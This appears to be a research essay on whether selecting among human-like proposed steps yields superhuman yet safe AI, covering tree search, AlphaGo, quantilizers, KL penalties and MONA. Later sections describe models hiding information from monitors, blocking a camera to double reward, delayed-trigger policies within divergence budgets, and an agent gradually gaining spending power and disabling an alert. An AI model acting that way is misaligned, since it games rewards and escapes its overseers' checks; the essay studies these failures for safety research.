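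*VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) later extended the method to models that fill in a text in any order, and *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extended it to images and planning. The second paper found that when the budget is small, the extra evaluations can use up enough of it to cancel out the gains.

A search that can go back may still do badly if it relies too heavily on the scores. Cinquin and colleagues also tried a search that always extends the highest-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree, so it can return to an earlier branch. It answered 46.0% of questions correctly, compared with 72.7% for choosing the best of eight whole solutions.

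Random choice helps for a different reason, as the driver's junction illustrates. Road A is worth 0.6 and road B 0.36 if a local drives on from there, so a driver who always takes the higher score never finds the best journey, which goes over the pass and is worth 0.9. Suppose she instead plans many routes, choosing at random at each junction and weighting each road by the local's probability of taking it multiplied by its score. She takes B in 37.5% of her plans, and then the unmarked turning in a quarter of those. Among 20 plans, the chance that at least one includes the best journey is about 86%, compared with 64% if she had copied the local. She can then compare the finished plans and keep the best. Rohatgi and colleagues make the same point more generally, that even with exact values, algorithms designed for sampling sometimes find better solutions than algorithms designed to maximise.

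Fadeeva and colleagues use random choice in this way. Their system accepts a proposed step with a probability that depends on the step's scores for validity and promise. If it rejects several steps in a row, it picks one of them. It builds several solutions like this and takes the most common answer. On average, this was more accurate than the alternatives they tested, which included beam search and voting on whole solutions.

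Joo and Klabjan still maximise a score but avoid relying on a single judgement. Their method subtracts a penalty when the partial solutions it keeps are similar, because they assume the evaluator makes similar mistakes about similar texts. With one of their proposers, the method's accuracy on 500 competition problems was 70.2%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary beam search and 65.8% for choosing the best of 64 whole solutions. It was best or tied for best in 14 of their 16 comparisons, so a more careful search can get better results from the same evaluator.

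### The human overseer

Byrnes's objection that supervisors can't rate plans built on unfamiliar concepts matters when the evaluator is a person or a model of one. An overseer outside the system can wait and judge the results. Step-level selection instead applies the overseer's judgement within the system's thinking, to half-formed plans. A learned model of the overseer won't judge an unfamiliar plan any better than the overseer would. Byrnes concludes that the overseer's knowledge and understanding then limit the system much more than they would if the overseer judged only the results.

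His other concern was the number of judgements. Judging ten candidates at each of 60 steps takes 600 judgements, or ten hours at a minute each. A company might pay for that if the document were important enough. A tree search with 1,000 simulations per step would need 60,000 judgements, or 25 working weeks. Even at one judgement per second, a person would need more than 130 working years to make the first billion of Byrnes's billions of judgements. A learned evaluator that replaces the person will make mistakes, and the search will find them.

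The usual argument for trusting overseers, that judging is easier than producing, is a good one when the work is finished. People recognise good jokes they couldn't have written, and checking a completed sudoku is much faster than solving it. The argument is much weaker for unfinished work, because judging perfectly whether a step is promising would require having already searched the paths that follow from it. A mathematician can often check a proof in an afternoon, but deciding whether a particular lemma will be useful may take as long as finding the proof.

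The overseer doesn't have to be perfect, though. In the 60-step task, any q above 0.6 is enough to beat the best of ten whole solutions, and experienced people can surely do that in their own field. An editor judging which of two outlines is likely to make the better article is right often enough to be worth paying. Researchers could easily measure q for people by completing half-finished solutions many times, then showing people pairs of the unfinished versions and asking which one did better on average. A result of 0.7 would make step-level selection attractive for essays and plans but nearly useless for long proofs.

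Work is also easier to judge in some fields than in others. A commenter on Byrnes's essay asked whether the most gifted people go into mathematics, rather than philosophy or long-term strategy, because others can check their work there. Byrnes thought this was part of the explanation, but also that some people simply enjoy thinking about numbers. Learned evaluators may have a similar bias. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) mentions evidence that step scorers judge the logic of mathematical notation better than the logic of reasoning in ordinary language.

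A second reply is that people need only judge finished work. The overseer rates complete results, and a model learns to predict those ratings from unfinished work, much as AlphaGo's value network learned to predict the winner of a game from a position partway through. People are most reliable at judging finished work, and they don't have to understand each intermediate idea as long as they can recognise a good result. But the model needs many rated results to learn from, and 160,000 human games were too few for AlphaGo's value network. Systematic error also becomes a problem again, because a search may reach partial solutions unlike any the model learned from.

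The third reply is that evaluators can get help. The most ambitious version is Christiano's bootstrapping, in which other AI systems help the overseer judge. More modest help may already make a big difference. When GPRM's scorer could see how a solution continued, its average score on two tests of finding errors rose from 61.6 to 72.6, with only about 10% more tokens. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues also found that the scorer did worse without a record of its own earlier judgements. An assistant could help a human overseer in the same way, for example by showing her three ways each outline could turn into an article, along with notes on what she thought of the earlier sections.

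If the assistant shows the overseer finished examples of each outline, she can judge an outline's promise partly by the quality of those examples, which people judge better. She still has to understand the examples, and she depends on the assistant to choose fair ones. If it completes one outline well and another carelessly, she will prefer the first even if the outlines are equally good.

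## Do human-like proposals contain the steps that are needed?

The argument's first premise is that good steps are usually among the ones people might suggest. When they aren't, even a perfect evaluator can't choose them.

### Rare steps and missing steps

The number of samples needed to find a step depends on how likely the step is. A step with probability p comes up once in 1/p draws on average, and a step with probability zero never comes up. A step that people take one time in 100 therefore needs about 100 draws, and one that they take one time in a million needs about a million.

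*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise for whole responses. Given a model and a source of good responses, it measures the share of the source's responses that the source gives at least N times as often as the model does. If each problem has one correct solution and the source always gives it, this is the share of problems that the model solves at most once in N attempts. The paper proves that this share determines, up to constant factors, how far best-of-n with about N draws falls short of the source.

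Average prediction error is a poor guide to coverage. In experiments on a graph puzzle, a model's predictions could keep improving on average during training while its coverage, and so its usefulness for proposing steps, got worse.

A language model gives every possible token some probability, so in principle it can produce any step. In practice, many systems sample only from the most likely tokens, for example those that together make up 95% of the probability. Every other token then has zero probability, however long the system samples. Even without such a cut-off, a step may be too rare to matter. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that choosing tokens completely at random would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. A step with probability p is practical to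 find only if 1/p is smaller than the number of draws the system can make.

### What strong chess players consider

In chess, we can directly measure how often a human model's suggestions include the moves people play. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) describes a program that predicts strong players' moves. A recent version of Maia lists the 16 moves to which it assigns the highest probability for a player's rating, Stockfish scores only those 16, and a small network uses the scores to adjust Maia's probabilities.

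Maia's list of 16 moves included the player's move in 99.9% of decisions by players rated 2500 to 2800, and in 99.7% of decisions by players rated above 3000. Such a long list makes a match easier, since 16 moves are almost half of the 35 or so that are legal in a typical position. Over all 1.56 million test decisions, Maia ranked the player's move first 62% of the time and in the top five 95% of the time.

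Small gaps in coverage also add up over a game. If misses are spread evenly, a list that misses 0.3% of the time will miss at least one of a player's 40 moves in about 11% of games. A list of five, which misses 4.7% of the time, will miss at least one in about 85% of games.

Carlson measured how much the whole program improved on Maia's predictions, using a score based on the probability given to the move played. The improvement was about 0.5% for players rated 2500 to 2800, 4% for 2800 to 2900, 12% for 2900 to 3000, and 22% above 3000. In a smaller experiment, adding the engine's scores to an otherwise identical version improved predictions by 2.3% at 2800 to 2900 and 9.6% above 3000.

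The chess results can't show that an engine helps to predict only elite players, because the program mostly had no engine scores for players below 2800. Carlson did test weaker players in Go, where search scores made no measurable difference for strong amateurs and improved predictions for professionals by about 2%. But that comparison is uneven, because the search scored every candidate for the professionals and only about a third of them for the amateurs.

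These results also don't show whether the *best* move was on the list, since the move a grandmaster plays often isn't the best one. In a sample of decisions, players rated above 2800 chose the engine's top choice among the 16 candidates only about half the time. The engine searched only those candidates, so it would have missed any better move outside the list. It would be easy to test this by having Stockfish search every legal move and counting how often its choice is among Maia's first 5, 10 or 16. Carlson's project already searched about 10 million positions, so the computation required should not be an obstacle.

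*Matilda* also supports the objection to the whole argument that strong players already search among their own candidates. When Maia's top move was a tactical mistake that lost at least the equivalent of a pawn, players rated above 3000 avoided it 83% of the time. The engine's scores helped most when the player had found the engine's move instead of Maia's. The same pattern appears in professional Go games from 2014 and 2015, before strong Go programs existed, so it doesn't come from memorising computer moves. If an expert already thinks of a few moves and checks them, a machine that does the same with human-quality judgement may only be copying an expert.

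This probably explains part of the gain from search in Maia and Allie, which imitate people's first ideas better than their calculation. But the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, cited by Carlson, found that even masters look deeply at only a handful of moves and calculate little more than weaker players do. If masters are better mainly because they think of the right moves, a model trained on their games may have much of that advantage. A machine could then check thousands of lines where a master checks a few, though how much this helps depends on the evaluator.

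### Move 37

In March 2016, in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37, which its network trained on human games had rated very unlikely. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page puts the chance of anyone playing it at 1 in 10,000 and credits the move with helping to win the game. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out that the move must have had a very high estimated value to overcome such a low probability.

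In AlphaGo's tree search, a low human probability only delays a move, and the delay can be calculated from the PUCT formula. Suppose the exploration constant c is 1, the favourite move has a prior of one half, and an untried move starts with a value 0.05 below the favourite's. (These are not AlphaGo's actual settings.) The search will first try a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 after about 260,000 simulations, and one with a prior of 1 in a million after about 2.5 billion. A prior 100 times lower therefore delays the first visit by a factor of about 10,000, whereas plain sampling would need only 100 times as many draws.

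A stricter system would almost certainly have missed move 37. If it had sampled ten moves from the human model, move 37 would have been among them about 0.1% of the time. A fixed list of the 16 most likely moves would probably have excluded it.

Move 37's odds of 1 in 10,000 don't show that no human would have played it, though people often describe it that way. Google DeepMind gives the same odds for move 78, which Lee Sedol played in the fourth game and which helped him win. A person can evidently find such a move, at least if he is one of the best players in the world and is thinking hard.

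### AlphaGo Zero

A year later, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, removed the human proposals. They suggested that learning from human experts might cap a program's performance. Their new program, AlphaGo Zero, was given the rules of Go and started with random play. At each move it ran a tree search with 1,600 simulations. It then trained its network to propose the moves the search had favoured and to predict the winner. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

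That score is weaker evidence about human proposals than it seems, because the two programs differed in other ways. When Silver and colleagues trained an older and a newer network design on the same games, the newer one was more than 600 Elo points stronger. Combining the proposer and the evaluator in one network added about 600 more. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, was rated 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee Sedol. Better engineering could therefore account for most of that 1,446-point gap.

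AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison. It used the same training method and network design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human moves and kept some hand-designed inputs. It was rated 4,858 and lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. Human data may have held Master back, though the other differences could also explain the result. Master had beaten the world's top professionals 60–0, so if starting from human moves imposes a ceiling, that ceiling is far above human level.

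Silver and colleagues also trained AlphaGo Zero's type of network on human games to propose moves and evaluate positions. They avoided the memorisation that had spoiled the earlier human-trained evaluator, partly by giving the game results little weight in training. This network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero's did, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero took 36 hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, so a player with a human-trained proposer and evaluator was apparently weaker than that version, at least with searches of about 0.4 seconds a move.

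Neither program shows what a proposer can achieve if it stays human-like, because AlphaGo Zero never had a human-like proposer and training changed Master's.

### Making the steps smaller

A step that people almost never take may consist of smaller steps that they take fairly often. Suppose people take the right step with a probability of one in a million, so finding it takes about a million samples. If it splits into four equally likely sub-steps, each has a probability of about 0.032, because 0.032 to the fourth power is about one in a million. Finding each sub-step then takes about 32 samples, and finding all four takes about 126.

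If a step of probability p is split into m equally probable parts, finding them all takes m × (1/p)^(1/m) samples on average, but only if the evaluator can recognise each correct part when it comes up.

| Number of sub-steps | Probability of each | Samples needed in all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 0.032 | 126 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 60 |
| 14 | 0.37 | 38 |
| 60 | 0.79 | 76 |

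Nearly all of the saving comes from the first few splits. Beyond about 14 sub-steps, the total number of samples rises again because every sub-step needs at least one.

The reduction in samples also depends on the improbability being spread across the sub-steps. If three of the four sub-steps have a probability of one half each, the fourth must have a probability of 8 in a million. Finding them all then takes about 125,000 samples, which is still an eighth of the number needed without splitting. An idea that depends on a single unlikely leap therefore still takes many samples to find. For example, a driver might reach the forestry track through several reasonable thoughts, such as looking for roads the quarry uses and asking which of them are open in winter. But if the track is unmarked and nothing else hints at it, dividing the decision won't help much.

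If each step is a single token, selection among random proposals can produce almost any text. Suppose a model picks tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000. With an evaluator that always identifies the right next token, it would produce any given text of 1,000 tokens after about 100 million samples. Coverage is therefore no longer much of a constraint, but the evaluator would need information in advance about how the text should continue.

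*Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, gives an idea of how hard such judgements are. Its experiments took a model trained to reason better and replaced some of its tokens with ones chosen by the same model before that training. The replacements mostly looked reasonable, and often meant the same thing to a human reader. Yet about 30 of them per response were enough to reduce one model's accuracy on competition problems from about 25% to 8%. A person choosing between those tokens would often have no reason to prefer the better one.

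Smaller steps therefore make the first premise easier to satisfy and the second harder. The best size is probably the smallest step whose promise the evaluator can still judge, such as a line of an argument or a paragraph of a plan.

### Whether training adds new reasoning

Researchers have tested the coverage of language models as part of a dispute about *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the method through which many recent models learn to reason. A model attempts problems, a program checks its answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The dispute is whether this teaches the model new reasoning or makes it more likely to use reasoning that the *base model*, which has only learned to predict text, could already produce.

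Yue and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem, before and after this training. In one experiment, training raised the share of new problems that a model solved on a single attempt from 10.2% to 28.3%. With 256 attempts, however, the base model solved 69.1% of the problems at least once, and the trained model solved only 63.9%. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, another trained model solved 19 after many attempts, and its base model solved the same 19 and four more. The researchers concluded that training mostly made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, while narrowing the range of problems it could solve. Training a model on a stronger model's reasoning did widen that range.

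*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that a model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer through bad reasoning. When the paper counted only attempts with both correct reasoning and a correct answer, training helped at every number of attempts. The objection is reasonable for mathematics, where answers are often short numbers. But Yue and colleagues had read the base model's solutions to the hardest competition problems it solved, and found correct reasoning for five of the six they could judge. They also found the same pattern in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is very hard.

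Other work attributes the disagreement to how the training is done. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) finds that the current recipe mostly preserves the base model's range of solutions, but doesn't claim that all such training must. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that the range can shrink at some stages of training and expand at others. At first, the model mostly repeats choices that have already earned a reward and rarely tries better ones to which it assigns a low probability.

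*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that ordinary training gets stuck because a model gets no reward for a problem it never solves, and so learns nothing from it. If a solution has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in each attempt, the chance of seeing it in eight attempts is less than 0.1%. The paper argues that a curriculum, which typically builds up from easier problems to harder ones, can take a model beyond what its base model can do. This resembles splitting a rare step, since each stage makes the next one achievable.

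The sceptical side of this dispute supports the argument about human-like proposals. If training only helps a model find what its base could already produce, then the base model's proposals already contained the steps it needed. *Sparse but Critical* gives evidence for this at the level of tokens. Where training had substantially changed a model's predictions, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time with one training method, and more than 90% with another. The paper acknowledges that the exceptions may still matter, because a long response can contain hundreds of changed tokens.

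*What RL Brings to Reasoning* tested how much a few such choices improve accuracy. Its hybrid system generated text with the base model but used the trained model's top-ranked token wherever it differed from the base model's, about 4% of the time. On 120 competition problems, the base model was right 10.0% of the time, the trained model 19.3%, and the hybrid 18.4%.

With 256 attempts per problem, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.6% for the base model and 61.4% for the trained one. Choosing between the two models for each whole response solved only 61.5%, so the hybrid's gain apparently came from combining them within a response. However, its lead over the base model could be due to chance, and it had to run both models at every token. The paper also says that the result doesn't prove that training creates new lines of reasoning.

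All of these experiments used problems with known answers, most of them written by people for other people to solve, so it is unsurprising that a model of human text covers the steps they need. The results are much weaker evidence about problems that nobody has solved.

### When the proposer learns from its own selected output

If a system trains its proposer on the steps that the evaluator selected, it can avoid a long search each time it needs a rare step. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master both worked this way, and reinforcement learning trains language models in a similar way.

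Suppose a human would propose a useful step with probability 1 in 10,000. The system draws ten candidates, and the evaluator always picks this step if it appears. The designers then train the proposer to match the distribution of selected steps exactly, and repeat the process. If the step has probability p in one round, it has probability 1 − (1 − p)^10 in the next.

| Rounds of retraining | Chance that the proposer suggests the step |
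|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 5 | 99.995% |

In each round, the system chooses among only ten suggestions from the current proposer, which by the usual formula moves it at most 1.4 nats from that proposer. But after five rounds, the proposer almost always suggests what people do once in 10,000 times, so its divergence from the original human model at this one step is about 9.2 nats.

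Retraining makes the evaluator's mistakes permanent in the same way. If the rare step is a trap that the evaluator overrates, the model becomes almost certain to propose it after five rounds. Steps the evaluator passes over become rarer and may eventually disappear from the samples. This would explain the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed.

To avoid overlooking good moves during training, AlphaGo Zero's designers mixed random noise into the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of one quarter. The noise let the search try any legal move, including good ones the network had rated too low, but it also meant that proposals were no longer limited to moves a person might play.

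Once the proposer has been retrained, the first premise requires only a chain of improvements that begins with things people might suggest, which is a much easier condition to satisfy. AlphaGo Master shows how far such a chain can lead, but its success isn't evidence of what human-like proposals can achieve. Designers who want every proposal to stay human-like have to keep the proposer fixed, as Carlson did with Maia, and draw the full number of samples every time they need a rare step.

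## Is the result still human-like, and is it still safe?

A designer who keeps the proposer fixed can promise that every step the system takes is one a person might have taken. That promise covers less than it seems to, because "human-like" can mean at least three things:

- *Plausible steps*: each step is one that a person might take.
- *Human frequencies*: the system takes each step as often as people do in the same situation.
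- *A typical whole*: the finished sequence is the sort of sequence that people produce.

A sequence of steps can be unlike anything a human would produce even when each step is human-like. In the same way, a fair coin often lands heads, but it almost never lands heads sixty times in a row.

Every particular run of sixty tosses has the same probability, 2^−60, or about one in 10^18, so low probability isn't what makes sixty heads strange. A messy run with 31 heads is just as improbable. Likewise, if each word on a 300-word page has a probability of one in ten given the words before it, the whole page has a probability of 10^−300, and it may still be perfectly ordinary.

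To call a run atypical, we need a feature that someone could have named before the tosses, such as the number of heads. More than 99% of runs have between 20 and 40 heads. We can also use a rival explanation, such as a two-headed coin. Sixty heads is 2^60 times as likely with that coin as with a fair one. We could invent a rival explanation for the messy run too, such as a machine built to produce exactly that run, but nobody would have thought of it before the tosses.

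If the system matches human frequencies at every step, given all the earlier steps, then the whole sequence is also typical of humans, because its probability is the product of the probabilities of the steps. Matching them only on average isn't enough. Sixty coin tosses that alternate between heads and tails contain thirty heads, but the pattern isn't typical of a fair coin. Allie's rate of matching human moves is also an average, and it hardly changed when search made Allie much stronger.

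Step-level selection deliberately departs from how often people take each step. In the 60-step task, drawing ten candidates raises the chance of a good step from 1/2 to 1,023/1,024. The whole result is then no longer typical of people, as it must be if it is to be superhuman. Since a superhuman system of this kind can't rely on typical results for its safety, it has to rely on the plausibility of the steps, a limit on how far the frequencies move, or people who check what it does.

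### How much selection goes unnoticed

KL divergence is the average amount of evidence that each observation gives someone who knows both distributions, so it roughly indicates how quickly they could notice the selection. With ten candidates per step, the 60-step system provides 0.685 nats per step, so they could be 100 to 1 sure (4.6 nats) after about seven steps. If the system instead picked the good option 60% of the time, each step would provide only 0.02 nats, and the same certainty would take about 230 steps.

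A real monitor has much less information than that. *Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) simulates chess players who secretly consult an engine in some positions. Honest players in the simulation play worse when the position gets complicated, while cheats play unusually well just afterwards. The paper's monitor tests for this pattern and adds up the evidence across games, with at most a 1% chance of ever flagging an honest player.

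In a match of 40 games, with 40 analysed moves in each, the monitor almost never flagged a player who got help with five or fewer moves per game. It flagged 15% of players who got help with eight moves, 79% with twelve, and all of them with twenty. In Keren's simulations, up to four well-timed engine moves per game were worth nearly 400 Elo points to a weak player. If the two simulations are comparable, a player could improve their results a great deal without the monitor flagging their moves, although the results themselves would reveal the help much sooner.

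All of these games are synthetic, and the simulated cheats show exactly the pattern that the monitor measures. Real cheats could be harder to catch, though they might be easier to catch if they are careless. Turk and Polson warn that the absence of an alarm is not evidence of innocence.

They also built a chess version of the alternating coin by rearranging the quality of moves in simulated honest games so that the best moves fell in the hardest positions. The average quality and the number of matches with the engine's first choice stayed exactly the same, so a statistic based on that number, like the one the chess federation FIDE relies on, could do no better than chance. The monitor that uses the order of events detected 61% of these players over a 40-game match.

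An overseer who only checks whether an AI system's steps look human on average would be in the same position as that first statistic.

### One quantilized choice, and ten

A quantilizer limits the frequency of each action directly, without a separate detection step. It picks only from the top fraction q of human actions, so the probability of each action in that fraction rises by a factor of 1/q, and the probability of every other action drops to zero. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, writes this limit as Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q, where D is the human distribution and Q is the quantilizer's.

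The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be under the human distribution. This holds for any kind of harm, including kinds the designer never thought of, which is the method's main attraction.

The guarantee is only useful if people rarely cause the harm themselves. *When to use quantilization* assumes that teachers may forget to mention some failures when they specify the goal, but not mistakes that they themselves often make. Carey adds that quantilization gives the best guarantee when the score overrates some actions, but that either plain imitation or plain optimisation gives a better one when the score underrates them.

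Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks where the score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, the designer wanted a one-legged robot to keep hopping forward, but the score only measured how far it leaned. An agent trained to maximise the score leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than score-maximising agents on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. They selected among whole recorded runs, so the experiments don't test what happens when the choice is repeated.

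When a quantilizer chooses repeatedly, the factors multiply. Suppose q is 0.1 and people choose a certain disastrous sequence of steps with probability 10^−12.

| Successive choices | Largest possible increase | Bound on the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10^−11 |
| 2 | 100 | 10^−10 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 10^−7 |
| 10 | 10^10 | 10^−2 |
| 12 | 10^12 | 1 |

After one choice, the disaster is still about as unlikely as it was before. After ten choices, the upper bound on its probability is one in a hundred, and from twelve choices on, the bound rules nothing out.

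The probability of the disaster reaches the upper bound of 10^−2 only if all ten steps score in the top tenth. For example, if people take each step 6.3% of the time, the quantilizer can take each one 63% of the time, so the probability of taking all ten is 0.63^10, or about 10^−2. If the scores are unrelated to the disaster, its probability stays around 10^−12. If one step always falls outside the top tenth, the disaster can't happen.

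The sequences to worry about are those in which every step looks useful. Steps that gain money, access or freedom from interruption are useful for almost any task, so an evaluator that scores usefulness may rate all of them highly.

MIRI acknowledged in its 2015 announcement that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, but a designer might still repeat the choice to solve hard tasks. Taylor and colleagues explain that the main difficulty with quantilizers is finding a distribution from which a random action is safe and a random action from the top 1% still solves the task. For a hard task, perhaps fewer than one human plan in a billion would work. Choosing step by step avoids this problem because good steps are much more common than good plans, but each choice weakens the safety guarantee.

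### Staying close to an imitator

Designers more often use a KL penalty to keep an agent close to a trusted policy. In practice, they have only a model that imitates that policy. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* argues that the difference between the policy and its imitation matters more as agents become more capable.

A system and a person can both have a small KL divergence from an imitator even when the system's divergence from the person is very large. Ordinary distance doesn't allow this, because two places close to a third must be close to each other. Suppose a person would never drive across a frozen lake, but an imitator that has seen few winter journeys gives the crossing a probability of 1%. The person's divergence from the imitator is about 0.01 nats. A system that crosses the lake 1% of the time has no divergence from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the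 person. A system that crosses every time still has a divergence of only 4.6 nats from the imitator.

Quantilizers have the same weakness, since the factor of 1/q applies to the imitator's probabilities and not to the person's.

The paper's main theorem concerns an idealised imitator, which considers every pattern of behaviour that a computer program could produce and gives more weight to shorter programs. One such pattern is "behave as this person always has until it snows in May, and from then on do whatever gets the highest score". If the extra condition takes 20 bits of code, the imitator gives this pattern about a millionth of the weight it gives to the plain one. The two patterns predict the same behaviour until it snows in May, so no earlier data can count against the longer one. After the snow, an agent can follow the high-scoring policy for the rest of its existence while adding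 a total of about 14 nats to its divergence from the imitator.

More training data doesn't help much. It uses up some of the simple events that could set off such a switch, but the paper proves that new events remain, and that the simplest of them gets more complicated extraordinarily slowly as the data grows.

An experiment with a real language model gave a milder version of this result. An agent played a teacher and earned a reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The same language model served as the student and as the imitator that the agent had to stay close to. In each conversation, the agent's total divergence from the imitator was limited to 10 or 20 nats.

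With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program gave an empty reply half marks. The first few silences used most of the nats, because once a transcript contains several silences, the language model itself predicts more of them. Another model compared the transcripts and rated the 20-nat teacher better than the unmodified one only 11% of the time. A budget of 10 nats allows behavior that the imitator would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. According to the paper, probably fewer than one in 22,000 human teachers would answer a student with repeated silence.

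The experiment doesn't confirm the theorem, since the high-scoring behaviour happened to be simple, and the worst result was rudeness. But the budgets were small compared with what step-level selection uses. Selection in the 60-step task moves about 41 nats from the proposer, twice the larger budget. The paper advises designers to count the total divergence over an episode instead of the divergence per token. In the experiment, longer conversations with the same total budget were at least as silent as shorter ones, despite the lower divergence per token.

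Selection could also come across a one-in-a-million switch by sheer number of draws, just as it comes across traps that the evaluator overrates.

### Approval without outcomes

A good argument on the other side is that people can follow plausible human steps, so an overseer can inspect them as they come. This is much harder with the output of a system that has invented its own way of working. The best-developed version of this idea is myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, a training method from *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025).

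Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a step for everything good that happens afterwards. MONA rewards it only for its immediate result and the overseer's approval, which is an estimate of how useful the step will be later. The agent still learns to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer, because it gets no reward for later payoffs the overseer didn't foresee.

The aim is to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings.

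In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Its reward depended on whether the tests were correct and whether the program passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass, and then wrote poor programs. With MONA, the model's measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

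In the second, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers rigged the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. Ordinary training led the model to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that read every summary found almost nothing to penalise. The researchers detected the trick by changing the nationality on the application and watching the decisions change. Under MONA, the decisions didn't depend on nationality.

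In the third test, an agent on a small grid was meant to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. If it blocked the camera with a box, it could push in two and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the published data from one version of this test, the agent cheated in 91.5% of runs with ordinary training and in none with MONA. With MONA, it did what the designers intended 99.9% of the time.

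Greedy selection by an overseer's approval resembles MONA, because later outcomes can't raise an earlier step's rating. A tree search that scores outcomes resembles ordinary reinforcement learning, because it passes a high score back to the steps that led to it. Pushing a box towards the camera looks harmless, but the search credits that step with part of the double score. Two systems could use the same proposer and take equally plausible steps, and only the one with the tree search would have found that blocking the camera raises the score.

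### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA can still do better than its overseer. If the approval for each step equals the step's value when an expert takes over afterwards, the agent does at least as well as the expert, by the policy improvement theorem. But this is only one round of improvement, so the driver at the junction would take the main road, worth 0.6, and never learn that she could do better over the pass. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to get with MONA, because its purpose surprised human experts. They don't recommend the method for current systems, which they consider too weak to justify the loss.

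Heath replaced the perfect overseer that gave approval in the camera test with a learned one. The best version never cheated, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence that learned overseers are safe, because an agent that rarely finishes the task has few chances to cheat. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so longer training might improve its performance or bring back the cheating.

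Giving the evaluator better foresight can undo the protection. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing the approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model completed the task. The hidden signals came back, because the model learned to write summaries that nudged the frozen copy towards the rewarded answer. Yet the step scorer that did best at mathematics did so because it saw how each candidate step continued. Seeing continuations helps an evaluator recognise promising steps, but it also means the evaluator can reward a step for a trick that only works later.

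Farquhar and colleagues recommend that the overseer predict how useful a step will be without seeing what the agent goes on to do. The system then depends on the overseer's understanding, with the limits Byrnes describes.

### Can harmless steps add up to a harmful plan?

Steps that are each acceptable can add up to a result that isn't. If payments over £10,000 need a second signature, five payments of £9,900 to the same supplier will each go through without one. An AI system that manages a building project might ask for access to the calendar, then for a purchasing card, then for the right to approve small invoices, and finally switch off an alert that keeps raising false alarms. A sensible manager could agree to each of these steps, but after the last one nobody would be checking what the system spends.

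Inspecting steps can still be useful. Harmless steps can combine in an enormous number of ways, and nearly all of the combinations are harmless too, so a harmful one is unlikely unless something favours it. A search that scores outcomes can directly favour a harmful combination if the evaluator overrates its result. MONA helps by removing that pressure.

MONA doesn't rule out the case in which every step is attractive in its own right. The building system needs no hidden plan, since each request does help to finish the project on time. An overseer who approves each request on its merits could push the probability of the whole sequence towards the quantilizer's bound without approving anything unreasonable. Farquhar and colleagues concede that an agent may still stumble into a multi-step hack under MONA, though they think this is much less dangerous than an agent searching for one. The building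 example seems to me a more likely way for MONA to fail.

### Three remedies and their price

One remedy is a *selection budget* for the whole sequence, which caps how much more likely the system may make any complete outcome. The table shows what different caps allow in the 60-step task, where an unaided proposer gets 30 good steps.

| Cap on any outcome's increase | Quantilizer over whole solutions | Best of 10 in blocks | Perfect choice of single steps until the budget runs out |
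|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.8 | 35.9 (one block of 60) | 31.6 |
| 1,000 | 42.8 | 40.2 (three blocks of 20) | 35.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 48.5 | 44.3 (six blocks of 10) | 40.0 |

A quantilizer over whole solutions achieves the highest possible average score under a given cap. Choosing single steps does worst, because each perfect choice doubles the probability of some outcomes and gains only half a point. The advantage of step-level selection is therefore that it saves computation, not that it achieves a higher score for the same risk. Limiting risk this way gives up most of the superhuman performance, because 59.9 good steps would require a cap of nearly 2^60, or about 10^18.

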